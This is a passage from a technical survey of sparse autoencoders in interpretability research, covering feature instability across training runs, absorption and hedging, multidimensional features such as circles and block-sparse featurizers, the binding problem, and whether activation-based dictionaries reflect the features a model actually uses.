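Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, enough to estimate how often each atom reappears across runs. About 52 percent of the atoms were stable, meaning that at least 95 percent of the other runs contained a similar atom. About 10 percent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 percent of runs.

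The unstable atoms were active less than half as often as the stable ones and tended to respond to surface details such as punctuation or word fragments. Removing unstable atoms did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even with four times as many removed to allow for their rarity.

The unstable atoms from different runs pointed in different directions but covered much the same lower-dimensional part of the activation space, so they weren't simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with synthetic data in which 20 of 100 features lay in a single plane. Different runs learned different directions within the plane, and an atom for one of these features reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Atoms for the other 80 features reappeared almost every time.

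More training reduces instability only up to a point. In the GPT-2 experiment, the unstable share leveled off at about 8 percent by 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) found that reconstruction converges long before the atoms do. It compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 2 percent of the atoms matched, rising to 29 percent with 50 million tokens.

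Measuring stability can also reveal a failure that description scores miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable atoms fell sharply, but descriptions of the atoms could still score well, as they had in a similar test by Bricken and colleagues.

One way to reduce instability is to pool the atoms from several runs, remove near-duplicates, and initialize a new SAE with those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, these SAEs reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary ones and had far fewer unstable atoms. Another is to go back from TopK to ReLU with an L1 penalty. On GPT-2, SAEs trained this way had less than 1 percent unstable atoms, but explained 83 to 86 percent of the variance, compared with 89 percent for the main TopK SAE.

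### The same dictionary with different codes

Even if every run gives the same dictionary, the codes can differ. Suppose a dictionary contains the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), and each code may use two of them. The activation (1.4, 1.4) is the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1), each at strength 1.4. It is also the sum of (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), each at strength 1. Both codes reconstruct the activation perfectly with two active atoms, but they share no atoms. The training objective of a TopK SAE doesn't favor either code, while an L1 penalty would favor the second because its total strength is lower. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, every encoder has an alternative that reconstructs equally well but activates different atoms on some inputs.

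A dictionary with the restricted isometry property can't have this problem. In the example, the dictionary maps the difference between the two codes, (1.4, 1.4, −1, −1), to the zero vector, which the property rules out.

Nobody can check this condition for a large dictionary. With 4,096 atoms and 40 active at a time, one would have to examine every set of 80 atoms, and there are roughly 10¹⁷⁰ of them. Nelson and colleagues therefore use an approximate form that covers only combinations found in the data. Take two inputs and let S be the set of atoms active in either one. The condition has to hold for codes that use the atoms in S, but not for combinations that never occur. They measure how far a set is from the ideal with a quantity that, for atoms of length one, comes to

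R(S) = (1/|S|) × the sum of (dᵢ·dⱼ)² over all ordered pairs of different atoms in S.

This is zero if the atoms are all perpendicular and about 1.46 for the four atoms above. Comparing all pairs of inputs would take too long, so for each input they use the 80 atoms with the largest scores, which are the most likely to be confused with each other.

They then prove that two SAEs will have nearly the same dictionary and codes if both meet the approximate condition and reconstruct every activation with little error, and if the data vary enough in which atoms occur together and how strongly. (While formalizing the proof in the proof assistant Lean, they found that one assumption about this variety was too weak and strengthened it.) The theorem covers only the kind of input the SAEs trained on, and it doesn't imply that the shared dictionary and codes are the true ones.

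Nelson and colleagues made three changes to a TopK SAE, adding them one at a time:

1. They allowed negative coefficients. AbsTopK keeps the k scores that are largest in absolute value, so one atom can represent both a direction and its opposite. Ordinary SAEs often learn two opposite atoms for this.
2. They added a penalty on R(S), which gives the version they call iSAE.
3. They replaced the one-pass encoder with five steps of an unrolled search, which gives iSAE-ME.

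Each version was tested on synthetic data with 4,096 features in 768 dimensions, and on activations from Pythia-160M. Code overlap is the number of atoms active in both runs' codes, divided by the number active in either.

| Version | Code overlap, synthetic | Atom similarity, synthetic | Code overlap, Pythia | Atom similarity, Pythia | Reconstruction error, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.113 | 0.606 | 0.398 | 0.813 | 0.166 |
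| AbsTopK | 0.487 | 0.935 | 0.631 | 0.873 | 0.177 |
| iSAE | 0.487 | 0.933 | 0.526 | 0.858 | 0.179 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.375 | 0.797 | 0.148 |

On the synthetic data, AbsTopK produced very similar dictionaries, but their codes overlapped by less than half. Orthogonal matching pursuit, a multistep encoder, raised the overlap to 0.914 on the same dictionaries, so most of the disagreement came from the one-pass encoder. On a harder synthetic dataset with clustered feature directions, the overlap with the multistep encoder was 0.873.

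On Pythia, the multistep encoder gave the least stable codes but also the lowest reconstruction error. Its overlap of 0.375 means that two runs share about 22 of the 40 active atoms per code, compared with about 31 for AbsTopK. Matching pursuit gave less overlap than the SAEs' own encoders for every version. Activations from the vision model DINOv2 showed the same pattern.

A more powerful encoder seems to make codes more stable when each activation has one correct sparse code. The synthetic data were built this way. On Pythia, reconstruction improved, but different runs still reached different solutions. Nelson and colleagues mainly blame optimization, with training settling on a different solution each time, though they accept that the dictionaries may also be too small. Song and colleagues' synthetic experiments make the second explanation plausible, since the similarity between runs was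 only 0.60 when 80 atoms had to cover 800 features. Pythia's activations may also not be sparse sums of fixed directions, in which case there would be no correct code to find. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that near-perfect results on data that fit the SAE's assumptions may not carry over to a language model.

AbsTopK, the most stable version, did slightly worse than plain TopK on all four downstream tests, which included detecting known concepts and removing a spurious correlation from a classifier.

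### Keeping atoms close to the data

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, found similar instability in vision models. For TopK SAEs trained on DINOv2, the average cosine similarity between matched atoms was about 0.5. They interpreted this to mean that half the concepts reappear when the seed changes and the rest are new. The same average could also mean that every atom rotated by 60 degrees, but the similarities Paulo and Belrose measured clustered at high and low values, which supports the first interpretation.

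Their solution is to restrict where atoms can be. In an archetypal SAE, every atom must lie in the convex hull of the activations, which means that it is a weighted average of real activations:

dᵢ = wᵢ₁a₁ + wᵢ₂a₂ + wᵢ₃a₃ + …,

where the weights are at least zero and add up to one. An ordinary SAE can place an atom anywhere, including in directions that no activation comes near. The constraint excludes these, so different runs have fewer dictionaries to choose from. A relaxed version lets atoms move slightly outside the hull. According to Fel and colleagues, it matches ordinary SAEs on reconstruction while being about as stable as classical dictionary learning. It also did better in their tests of whether atoms line up with a classifier's directions and separate artificial mixtures of concepts.

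Those tests are important because a constraint can make a dictionary stable without making its atoms more accurate. For example, a method that always returned the same arbitrary dictionary would be perfectly stable. The hull can also exclude the correct direction. If every picture of a dog also contains some background, the pure "dog" direction may lie outside the hull, in which case every atom for "dog" will include some background.

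### Splitting

Retraining can't reveal errors that the loss encourages. The mildest is splitting, in which several specific atoms replace one general atom. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports an example in Gemma Scope, where one atom responded to tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another to those starting with a capital "L".

To see why training favors splitting a feature, let p be the direction for a letter and x a perpendicular direction for its case. A capital gives the activation p + x/2, and a lowercase letter gives p − x/2. A dictionary with only the atom p leaves a squared error of 1/4 on each activation. Adding atoms for x and −x removes the error, but each activation then needs two active atoms. Two split atoms, one along each activation, also remove the error, but only one is active at a time.

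Chanin and colleagues detected splitting by checking whether a classifier for the first letter got much better when it could use one more atom. They found splitting more often in sparser SAEs. It isn't necessarily a problem, since both atoms are easy to identify and someone interested in the letter can combine them.

### Absorption

Absorption is more serious because a general atom fails to activate in some of the cases it should cover. In one Gemma Scope dictionary, an atom seemed to detect tokens that start with "S", but it did not activate on the token "short". Another atom that responded to variants of "short" activated instead.

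The "short" atom encoded the first-letter information in place of the main atom. Its direction had only about a fifth as large a "starts with S" component as the main atom's, but its activation on this token was about five times the main atom's usual activation. Suppressing the "short" atom strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the atom's direction, suppressing it no longer had a significant effect.

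Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty whenever one feature implies another. Let the perpendicular unit vectors f₁ and f₂ represent "starts with S" and "short", so that the token "short" gives the activation f₁ + f₂. With an atom for each feature, the code has two active atoms with a total strength of 2. If the second atom instead points along f₁ + f₂, it can reconstruct the activation alone, at a strength of about 1.41. The first atom must then be inactive on "short", which is the case if its encoder direction is f₁ − f₂. Both codes reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the second is sparser. Chanin and colleagues proved that the penalty keeps falling as absorption increases. In their toy experiments, a weaker form of absorption appeared even when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5 percent of the time.

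"A is for Absorption" measures the absorption rate on tokens whose first letter a linear probe identifies correctly. The rate is the share of those tokens on which the letter's own atoms are all silent and one other atom, partly aligned with the probe, has by far the largest effect on the model's answer. This probably underestimates the problem, because it leaves out cases where the main atom is only weakened or several atoms take over together. Every SAE tested in the paper showed absorption, including hundreds of public ones, and wider and sparser SAEs had more of it. More training data doesn't seem to fix the problem, since Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on a tenth of the data or less often had less absorption than their reference SAE.

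The best-known fix for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, which greatly reduced it on Gemma 2 2B. Without a fix, a detector for something like deception could look reliable in most examples and still have undetected gaps.

### Hedging

Using fewer atoms to avoid absorption creates the opposite error, as Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging*. If the dictionary has room for only one of two correlated features, the atom it learns mixes both.

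Suppose f₁ occurs alone in 30 percent of activations and together with f₂ in 10 percent, and f₂ never occurs alone. An SAE with a single atom could learn f₁ exactly, but it would then miss f₂ completely, for an average squared error of 0.1. If the atom tilts about 17 degrees towards f₂, it reconstructs f₁ slightly worse but recovers part of f₂, and the error falls to about 0.07. Squared error penalizes one large mistake more than several small ones, so training produces the mixed atom. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help in this case, because the mixed atom is active no more often than the pure one. If the features tend not to occur together, the atom includes a negative component of f₂.

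To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 atoms to a trained dictionary and continued training. If the old atoms had been hedging, they should lose the part of their direction that the new atoms now cover. The researchers measured this change and subtracted the amount expected for random directions. In one example, a new atom detected links to CSS stylesheets in web pages. The old atom that lost the most of this direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links.

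Hedging was much worse in dictionaries with 4,096 atoms or fewer. It decreased with width but was still present at 65,536 atoms, the largest size tested. Since even the widest dictionaries seem to miss some features, and most features correlate with others, some hedging is likely in every SAE for a language model.

Hedging also affects Matryoshka SAEs, whose smallest sets of atoms work like very narrow dictionaries. Chanin and colleagues could make hedging and absorption partly cancel by giving the smaller sets less weight in the loss. This works because absorption subtracts the specific feature from the general atom's encoder vector, while hedging adds it. On Gemma 2 2B, a Matryoshka SAE that weighted each set about three-quarters as much as the next larger one did better on several tests than a standard SAE or an ordinary Matryoshka SAE. No single weighting works for every feature, though,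 because the sizes of the two errors vary by feature.

### Good reconstruction without recovery

These explanations describe which dictionary minimizes the loss, but training may not find it. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, September 2026) tested this with 256 known features in 64 dimensions. In some versions, certain features occurred only together with a "parent" feature, which should encourage merged atoms. In versions without this nesting, each feature was active in one input out of 32, so about 8 were active at a time. Recovery meant that every feature had its own atom with a similarity of at least 0.95.

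None of the 200 ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty recovered the dictionary, and none had an atom that met the definition of a merger. The SAEs reconstructed their inputs nearly perfectly, but the atom that best matched a typical feature had a similarity to it of only about 0.5 to 0.7. Doubling the training time in one setting made almost no difference. Another 3,300 SAEs trained with a more common optimizer gave the same result, although a third of them had too few atoms to succeed.

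The problem should often be solvable in principle. By the earlier estimate with C = 2, finding 8 active features out of 256 takes about 55 dimensions if the dictionary is known. This leaves little margin, and inputs with 10 or more active features exceed the limit. But the SAEs still failed when every feature belonged to a parent–child pair, even though only about 4 features were active on average, well within the limit.

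The codes had roughly 75 to 120 active atoms in a space of 64 dimensions, which helps explain the good reconstruction, since an SAE can reconstruct almost anything with that many atoms. The result is therefore a clear warning against using reconstruction as evidence of recovery, but weaker evidence about SAEs in general. The largest L1 penalty was 0.01, for features with strengths of 1 to 2, and someone who saw such dense codes in practice would probably have tried a much larger one. However, the atoms were already further from the true features at 0.01 than at 0.003. Plascencia didn't test TopK or other newer designs, which limit the number of active atoms directly. Testing these designs and classical sparse coding on the same data would show how much of the failure comes from the L1 penalty and how much from the one-pass encoder.

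## Features that occupy more than one dimension

Writing an activation as z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … gives each feature one direction and one strength. This suits a property like "this text is French", which is either absent or present to some degree, but not the day of the week, which cycles through seven values, or color, which varies in hue and lightness. A network can store properties like these last two as circles, curves or surfaces that extend over several dimensions. An SAE can still reconstruct the activations, but it tends to split each such property into many atoms.

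### How many atoms a circle takes

Suppose a model represents the time of the week as a point (cos θ, sin θ) on the unit circle. Noon on Monday is at 0 degrees, noon on Tuesday is at about 51 degrees, and the midnight between them is halfway. Two coordinates describe every point exactly.

A code with only one active atom needs a much larger dictionary. If n atoms point in evenly spaced directions, the error is largest halfway between two of them, where it is sin(180°/n) times the activation's length even at the best strength. With seven atoms, one for noon on each day, the error at midnight is 43 percent. Keeping it below 10 percent at all times takes 32 atoms, and keeping it below 1 percent takes 315. For points on a sphere, which need three coordinates, keeping the error below 10 percent takes more than 400 atoms.

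Allowing two atoms to be active at once removes the error, because the three directions described earlier, 120 degrees apart, can then reconstruct any point in the plane. But training for sparsity favors many atoms that are active one at a time, as it does in splitting. For example, an L1 penalty discourages a high total strength, and a point on the circle midway between two neighboring atoms needs a total strength of 2 with three evenly spaced atoms but only 1.11 with seven.

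Bhalla, Fel and colleagues call this outcome tiling in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026). The alternative is capture, in which a small, fixed group of atoms spans the whole shape and is used at every point on it. Tiling could explain some of the instability between training runs, because rotating all the atoms around the circle by the same angle gives an equally good dictionary. It could also explain why steering with a single atom often works badly, because pushing activations along one atom's direction soon moves them off the curve.

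They trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and counted how many atoms it took to reconstruct known curves. The explained variance leveled off only when they used many more atoms than the curve had dimensions. For calendar years, some atoms carried information about the decade, and others were active on years with the same last digit. Someone who studied one of these atoms alone could easily miss that it was part of a representation of dates. However, the last digit may well be a feature in its own right, so an atom on a curve is not necessarily a fragment of something larger.

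### When a feature counts as multidimensional

A definition has to exclude groups of ordinary features that merely appear side by side. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, do this by asking whether a feature splits into simpler ones. Take the vector that a feature contributes on the inputs where it is active. The feature is reducible if one can rotate and shift its coordinates, then divide them into two parts, u and v, that meet either of these conditions:

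- u and v are statistically independent.
- u and v don't occur together, so the feature is a mixture of two lower-dimensional ones.

A feature with two or more dimensions that doesn't split in either way is an irreducible multidimensional feature.

The separability index, which tests the first condition, is the smallest mutual information between u and v that any rotation can achieve. Mutual information measures how much one part reveals about the other, and is zero if the parts are independent. The mixture index, which tests the second condition, is the largest share of inputs on which a single linear function of the feature is zero, within a tolerance ε. The online notes *feature manifolds* give one-hot encoding, in which only one entry is non-zero, as a typical mixture.

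An object's position in a picture splits into two features if its horizontal and vertical coordinates are independent. The seven days of the week, if equally common and evenly spaced on a circle, don't split this way. Even when the axes are rotated to make the coordinates as independent as possible, one coordinate gives about 1.95 bits of information about the other, compared with the 2.81 bits needed to identify the day. The mixture index, which is the largest share of points on a single straight line, is at most 2/7 for the days because no line passes through more than two of them. It would be at least 1/2 for two perpendicular features that never occur together.

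These tests don't show whether the circle is one feature. The seven days exclude each other, so they could be seven separate features in superposition, like the five in the pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found. The tests can't rule this out because they only cover splits into perpendicular parts. Better evidence for a single feature would be that the days follow calendar order around the circle, since separate features could be in any order. Further evidence would be that points between two days represent times between them.

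### Circles and curves in language models

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, first released in 2024, reported circles for the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Engels and colleagues found them by training SAEs, clustering atoms with similar directions, and reconstructing activations from one cluster at a time. The circles represented time continuously, which is hard to explain if each day is a separate feature.

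Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B used the circles for modular addition, such as working out which day comes two days after Saturday. When Engels and colleagues moved a model's activation along the circle, its answer changed as predicted. This is strong evidence that the circle plays a role in the calculation, although the experiments covered only two short cycles, the days of the week and the months of the year.

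More recent work has found many other shapes. Bhalla and colleagues varied one concept at a time in template sentences and plotted the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. Colors formed a curved surface, with hue running around it and lightness along it. Ages and temperatures also formed smooth shapes. The plots alone are weak evidence, because any model whose activations change smoothly with temperature will trace a curve when little else in the sentence varies. But moving an activation gradually from the average for one value to the average for the next also changed the model's output smoothly, so the model uses the positions in between.

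These studies also differ on how to find the atoms that belong to one shape. Bhalla and colleagues found that grouping atoms by the similarity of their directions, as Engels and colleagues had done, failed for colors, days and temperatures, and that statistics on which atoms were active together worked better. One successful method fitted an Ising model, from physics, which gives each pair of atoms a positive or negative coupling after allowing for how often each is active. Couplings tend to be positive between atoms that jointly span a shape and negative between atoms that tile it, because tiling atoms are active in place of one another. The comparison covered only three atoms for each of three concepts, but the Ising model also found a previously unknown shape for the degree of measurement error in scientific texts.

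### Fitting a curve to labeled examples

Bending a curve through extra dimensions makes more information available to linear probes. If the years from 1950 to 2020 lay along a straight line, the output of every linear probe would rise or fall steadily, and none could single out the 1980s. If each year instead had the coordinates (t, t²), with t running from −1 in 1950 to 1 in 2020, a linear probe could compute −t², which peaks in 1985. With more bends, linear probes can single out more periods.

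Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, uses this connection to recover curves from activations with known values. The method, called the Manifold Probe, assumes that a value t contributes

f₁(t)u₁ + f₂(t)u₂ + …

to the activation, where each f is a smooth function and each u a direction. It works in two stages:

1. Find the function f₁ that a linear readout w·a + b can predict most accurately. The function must have a mean of zero and a variance of one, or a constant would win. Then find f₂ in the same way, with the condition that it is uncorrelated with f₁, and so on.
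2. For each function, use linear regression to find the direction u in which the activation moves as the function changes.

Modell applied the method to Llama 2-7b with the titles of 29,503 songs, films and books and the names of 17,381 places in the United States. The best-predicted function of the release date was almost the year itself, and the next ones were curved. After a rotation to make them easier to interpret, the date functions separated the decades, and the place functions picked out many individual states. Adding the point for a chosen year to the activation made the model more likely to give a release date near that year. This effect varied greatly with the target year and the layer, and disappeared in the last third of the model.

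The method relies on the strong assumption that the labeled value is independent of everything else in the activation. Song release dates, for example, are related to genre and style, so part of the recovered curve may represent how a song sounds rather than when it came out. The method can also need tens of thousands of labeled examples, and it finds only concepts that someone has thought to label.

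### Finding subspaces from nearest neighbors

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, look for subspaces without using labels. They assume that features come in groups whose members exclude each other. For example, the previous token can't be both "the" and "a". Features in the same group can overlap with little interference because only one is active at a time, while features from different groups often occur together, so they are better kept perpendicular. A toy network with 12 dimensions and two groups of 20 features learned this arrangement.

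Neighbor distance minimization (NDM) rotates the activations and divides the new coordinates into blocks. It adjusts the rotation to reduce the distance between each activation and its nearest neighbor within each block. Suppose one group has three features in a horizontal plane and another has two along the vertical axis. If we project the activations onto the horizontal plane, they fall on three rays, so each has close neighbors. If we project them onto a vertical plane, the two groups mix and the points scatter over an area. To choose the number and size of the blocks, NDM starts with small ones and merges any pair with high mutual information.

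They tested the blocks on GPT-2 Small, where earlier research had identified which intermediate results the model uses for certain tasks. They replaced the contents of one block at a time with those from another input and measured how concentrated the effects were, on a scale from 0 (evenly spread) to 1 (all in one block). Across five tests, NDM averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for the best alternative and 0.21 for a random rotation. In two tests, the alternative did better before adjustments for block size and variance. Still, it is impressive that a method based only on distances finds variables that a circuit uses.

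NDM's blocks are perpendicular to one another, so together they can't have more dimensions than the activation does. This limits how many variables NDM can find. When a block holds many overlapping values, one still has to work out which value is present.

### Sparsity over blocks

Block-sparse featurizers (BSFs) can have far more blocks than would fit at right angles, because they use only a few for each activation. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, write the activation as

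a ≈ D₁z₁ + D₂z₂ + D₃z₃ + …,

where each D is a matrix of b directions instead of one atom, and each z is a list of b coordinates instead of one strength. The length of z gives the strength of the feature, and its direction gives the position within the feature, such as which day it is. Only the number of active blocks has to be small. An active block can use all its coordinates at no extra cost, so a circle costs no more than a line.

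The simplest version computes every coordinate with a linear map, keeps the k blocks whose coordinate vectors are longest, and sets the rest to zero. The Grassmannian version also keeps the directions within each block perpendicular and uses the same directions for encoding and decoding. The group lasso version shortens every block's vector by a threshold and sets vectors shorter than the threshold to zero. All three are trained mainly to reduce reconstruction error.

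None of them applies ReLU to the coordinates. If a block has two perpendicular directions and neither coordinate can be negative, the block can produce only a quarter of the plane, so a full circle takes four such blocks. With signed coordinates, one block is enough. Fel, Kowal and Byun say in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that removing the ReLU mattered for every version. Removing it also has a drawback, because requiring nonnegative strengths helps make a code unique, as it did for the three features in a plane.

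Fel and colleagues first tested BSFs on artificial data with 128 known shapes in 128 dimensions, four active at a time. Half were line segments, and the rest were circles, spheres and other curved shapes. A single BSF block reconstructed 93 to 97 percent of the variance of a shape's contribution, on average. A TopK SAE managed about 53 percent, even when it could use as many atoms as the shape had dimensions. SMixAE, another method with multidimensional units, improved from 71 to 85 percent when the researchers removed its version of ReLU and changed how it selected units. They made both changes together, so their separate effects are unknown. The data fit the BSF's assumptions exactly, so the test shows that the method works when those assumptions hold.

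Block sizes were compared on the vision model DINOv3 by description length, the number of bits needed to specify the active blocks, their coordinates, the remainder and the dictionary. The Grassmannian version gave the shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four dimensions. The simplest version did best with blocks of one to three dimensions, so single directions were sometimes good enough.

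The average stable rank of blocks stayed between two and four when they had up to 16 dimensions available, and Fel and colleagues interpret this as the typical dimensionality of a visual concept. But stable rank gives little weight to minor directions. Effective rank, another of their measures, was about 10 for 16-dimensional blocks in two of the three versions. A block with several dimensions also might not be an irreducible feature, because it might combine ordinary features that often occur together, which is sparser than activating a separate block for each.

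Two case studies provide stronger evidence for blocks. InceptionV1 has neurons that each detect curves at a particular angle, and SAE atoms cover most of the angles in between. A single BSF block stayed active at every angle. As the researchers rotated a curve through a full turn, 59 percent of the variance in the block's output came from a component that completed one cycle, 18 percent from one that completed two, and 12 percent from one that completed three. The two-cycle component is the same for a curve and its 180-degree rotation, which explains why some of InceptionV1's neurons respond to both.

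In the other case, they rendered 12 objects under an artificial sun and searched DINOv3's blocks for ones that followed the lighting. One block tracked brightness and another tracked shadow on all 12 objects. Because the sun's position was known, this evidence is more convincing than a judgment about example images, although a search over thousands of blocks is likely to find some good matches by chance.

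BSFs may not work as well on language models. Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks in their current form are the wrong assumption for language, and that hierarchical or time-dependent features will need different units.

### Sums of convex regions

An earlier study led by Thomas Fel questions whether features should have unlimited strengths at all. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained an archetypal SAE with 32,000 atoms on DINOv2. The atoms formed tighter clusters than one would expect from nearly perpendicular directions, and a few atoms for position were active almost everywhere. The researchers proposed the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, named after a way of adding shapes. It describes an activation as

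a = p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …,

where each p is a weighted average of landmark points from one group. The weights in a group are at least zero and add up to one, and only a few groups contribute to any activation. For a picture of a rabbit, one group might place the activation near "rabbit" among animals, another near "brown" among colors, and a third near "fluffy" among textures.

In an ordinary sparse code, one can keep increasing the strength of "rabbit". Under this hypothesis, the activation can move towards the "rabbit" landmark only until it gets there, and this moves it away from the landmarks for other animals. This would explain why steering a model further along a direction eventually stops working or has the opposite effect.

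Attention is a possible mechanism. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, with weights that sum to one, and the block adds up the heads' outputs. This matches the form of the hypothesis, but the vectors change from image to image, so attention alone doesn't provide fixed landmarks.

Fel and colleagues report that straight lines between activations left the region where the data lay, while paths through neighboring activations stayed in it. They also report that about ten landmarks per image reconstructed the activations at least as well as the SAE, and that the codes showed groups of concepts that worked together. These results fit the hypothesis, but straight lines would also leave the data if features were curved. The landmark comparison is also uneven, because fitting ten points to one image is easier than fitting one dictionary to all images.

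Even if the hypothesis is correct, the activations may not determine the groups. Suppose the activations fill a regular hexagon. Adding three line segments in different directions gives this shape, and so does adding a triangle to its mirror image. The activations could therefore come from three features that each vary along a line, or from two features with three landmarks each. Fel and colleagues conclude that researchers will need other information from inside the network, such as attention weights and the outputs of individual heads.

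### Which color belongs to which shape

All these methods add features, and when an activation represents two objects, a plain sum can't show which color goes with which shape. A blue triangle and a red square give the same sum as a blue square and a red triangle. This is the binding problem, and no dictionary or search can recover a distinction that the activation doesn't contain. A transformer can partly avoid the problem by representing the two objects at different tokens, but an activation that describes both must combine their features in some way other than a plain sum.

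Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, survey several ways to do this. One is to give each object its own slot. If x is the sum of the first object's features and y is the sum of the second's, the network can store

Ax + By,

where A and B are two different fixed matrices. "Blue" now has one direction in the first slot and another in the second, so the two scenes no longer match. The activation is still a sparse sum, but an SAE would need two atoms for every feature, one per slot. Wattenberg and Viégas call the duplicates echo features.

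Echo features could mislead someone trying to change a model's behavior. Suppose each activation stores the current token's features directly and the previous token's features through a matrix A. Toxic content then has two directions, v and its echo, Av. A probe trained on harmless words that follow toxic ones would find Av. Removing that direction might do little if the model's next-word prediction depends mainly on v. Researchers could look for echo features by testing whether one linear map turns many of a dictionary's atoms into other atoms in the same dictionary.

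A different scheme multiplies features instead of adding them. Let blue and triangle both be (1, 0), and let red and square both be (0, 1). Multiplying each entry of the color by each entry of the shape gives a two-by-two table. A blue triangle puts a 1 in the top left, and a red square puts a 1 in the bottom right. A blue square and a red triangle put 1s in the other two corners, so the scenes are easy to tell apart.

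These tables are much larger than the original vectors, so a network would have to compress them. The number of possible atoms also grows quickly. With 100 colors and 100 shapes, there could be 10,000 directions for combinations instead of 200 for separate features. Many combinations would be too rare for an SAE to learn. The dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied had separate atoms for prepositions in scientific texts and in discussions of poetry, as one would expect if the network bound features by multiplication. But splitting produces similar atoms without any binding, so this is weak evidence.

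The third scheme links related items by giving them matching ID vectors. In a text about a blue triangle and a red square, the activations for "blue" and "triangle" would carry similar ID vectors, while those for "red" and "square" would share a different one. Wattenberg and Viégas cite earlier work suggesting that some transformers bind information this way. Because only the match between the vectors matters, they could be effectively random in each new text, and an SAE might then find no recurring directions to learn. Decomposing the activation for "blue" also wouldn't reveal which shape is blue, since that requires comparing its ID vector with those at other tokens.

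## Features of the activations and features of the model

A dictionary for one layer depends only on that layer's activations, not on what the rest of the network does with them. The features of the activations are those that describe them most efficiently, while the features of the model are the variables it uses in its computation. Several researchers argue that the two can differ, and that a method that uses only activations can't distinguish them.

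### Structure that the network ignores

The argument has three premises:

1. Training data contain more statistical structure than any network can learn to use. Text reflects countless regularities of the world, and a network of limited size can exploit only some of them.
2. Much of the unused structure survives in the activations, because every layer computes its activations from the input.
3. Activations alone don't reveal which structure later layers use. Two networks could have identical activations in one layer and do different things with them afterwards, but an SAE trained on that layer would find the same atoms in both.

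It follows that such a method may find features that the network ignores, or divide the features it does use in the wrong places.

For example, suppose the activations in some layer follow a curve through ten dimensions. An SAE with 500 atoms will tile the curve, each atom covering a short stretch. Later layers might instead read 100 directions, which divide most of the curve more coarsely than the SAE does but a few important stretches more finely. The SAE can't find this division, because the shape of the curve doesn't indicate which stretches are important. In GPT-2 Small, SAEs do tile a curve that represents a token's position. Similarly, Matryoshka SAEs favor separate "red" and "triangle" atoms over a "red triangle" atom, but the separate atoms are the model's features only if later layers read color and shape separately.

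A network's computation also creates structure in the activations that later layers don't use. Suppose three neurons have the values ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x − 2), and the next layer adds them up with weights 1, 2 and 2. For x between 0 and 3, the result approximates x². At x = 3, for example, the neurons' values are 3, 2 and 1, and the sum is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. The only direction that matters to the network is (1, 2, 2). But if x is spread evenly between 0 and 3, the first principal component of the activations points about 37 degrees away from it. The derivatives of the output with respect to the three neurons, in contrast, are 1, 2 and 2 for every x. We could also look up the output weights in this small network, but the important directions are much harder to find in a real layer, where thousands of such computations may share the same neurons.

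### Features that don't form a dictionary

Another argument is that even the correct features might not add up to the activations. Suppose a language model represents 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional part of the residual stream. Fifty perpendicular directions represent attributes such as size and furriness, and each animal's direction is a combination of these. Some parts of the model use the animal directions, perhaps to look up facts about elephants. Others use the attribute directions, perhaps to infer that a furry animal could affect someone with allergies. The model may also use its "size" direction for houses and economies.

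Linear probes can read both kinds of feature. Suppose the "elephant" direction has length one and a component of 1/√50 or −1/√50 (about ±0.14) along each attribute. If the activation is exactly this direction, the "elephant" probe gives 1 and each attribute probe gives about ±0.14. If the signs of the components are random, probes for other animals also typically give scores of about 0.14 in size, so the elephant is easy to identify.

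A dictionary of all 1,050 directions cannot reconstruct the activation if its strengths match the values the model uses, whether or not the sum is sparse. "Elephant" at strength 1 already equals the entire activation, and so does the sum of the fifty attributes at their own strengths. Adding both gives twice the activation.

Every way to avoid this problem makes some circuit look more complicated. With only animals in the dictionary, a circuit that uses "size" seems to depend on 1,000 animals. With only attributes, a circuit for elephant facts seems to depend on fifty attributes. If we keep both and halve all the strengths, the sum is right, but each circuit has connections to both the animals and the attributes.

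One objection is that an elephant in this model is just a bundle of attributes, so the attributes are the real features. If the model also had a label direction for each animal, separate from its attributes, an ordinary dictionary would work. The response is that some circuits treat the "elephant" direction as a unit, and describing those circuits using fifty attributes makes them as hard to understand as describing them using neurons. The example is hypothetical, and nobody has shown how common this arrangement is in real models.

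### Sorting the features afterwards

Defenders of activation-based methods reply that interventions can show which features the model uses. If removing or strengthening an atom has the expected effect on the output, the model probably uses it. Critics accept this as some evidence, but point out that an atom close to one of the model's features would also have roughly the expected effect. Nobody knows exactly what the ideal effect would be, so it's hard to distinguish an approximate feature from a correct one this way.

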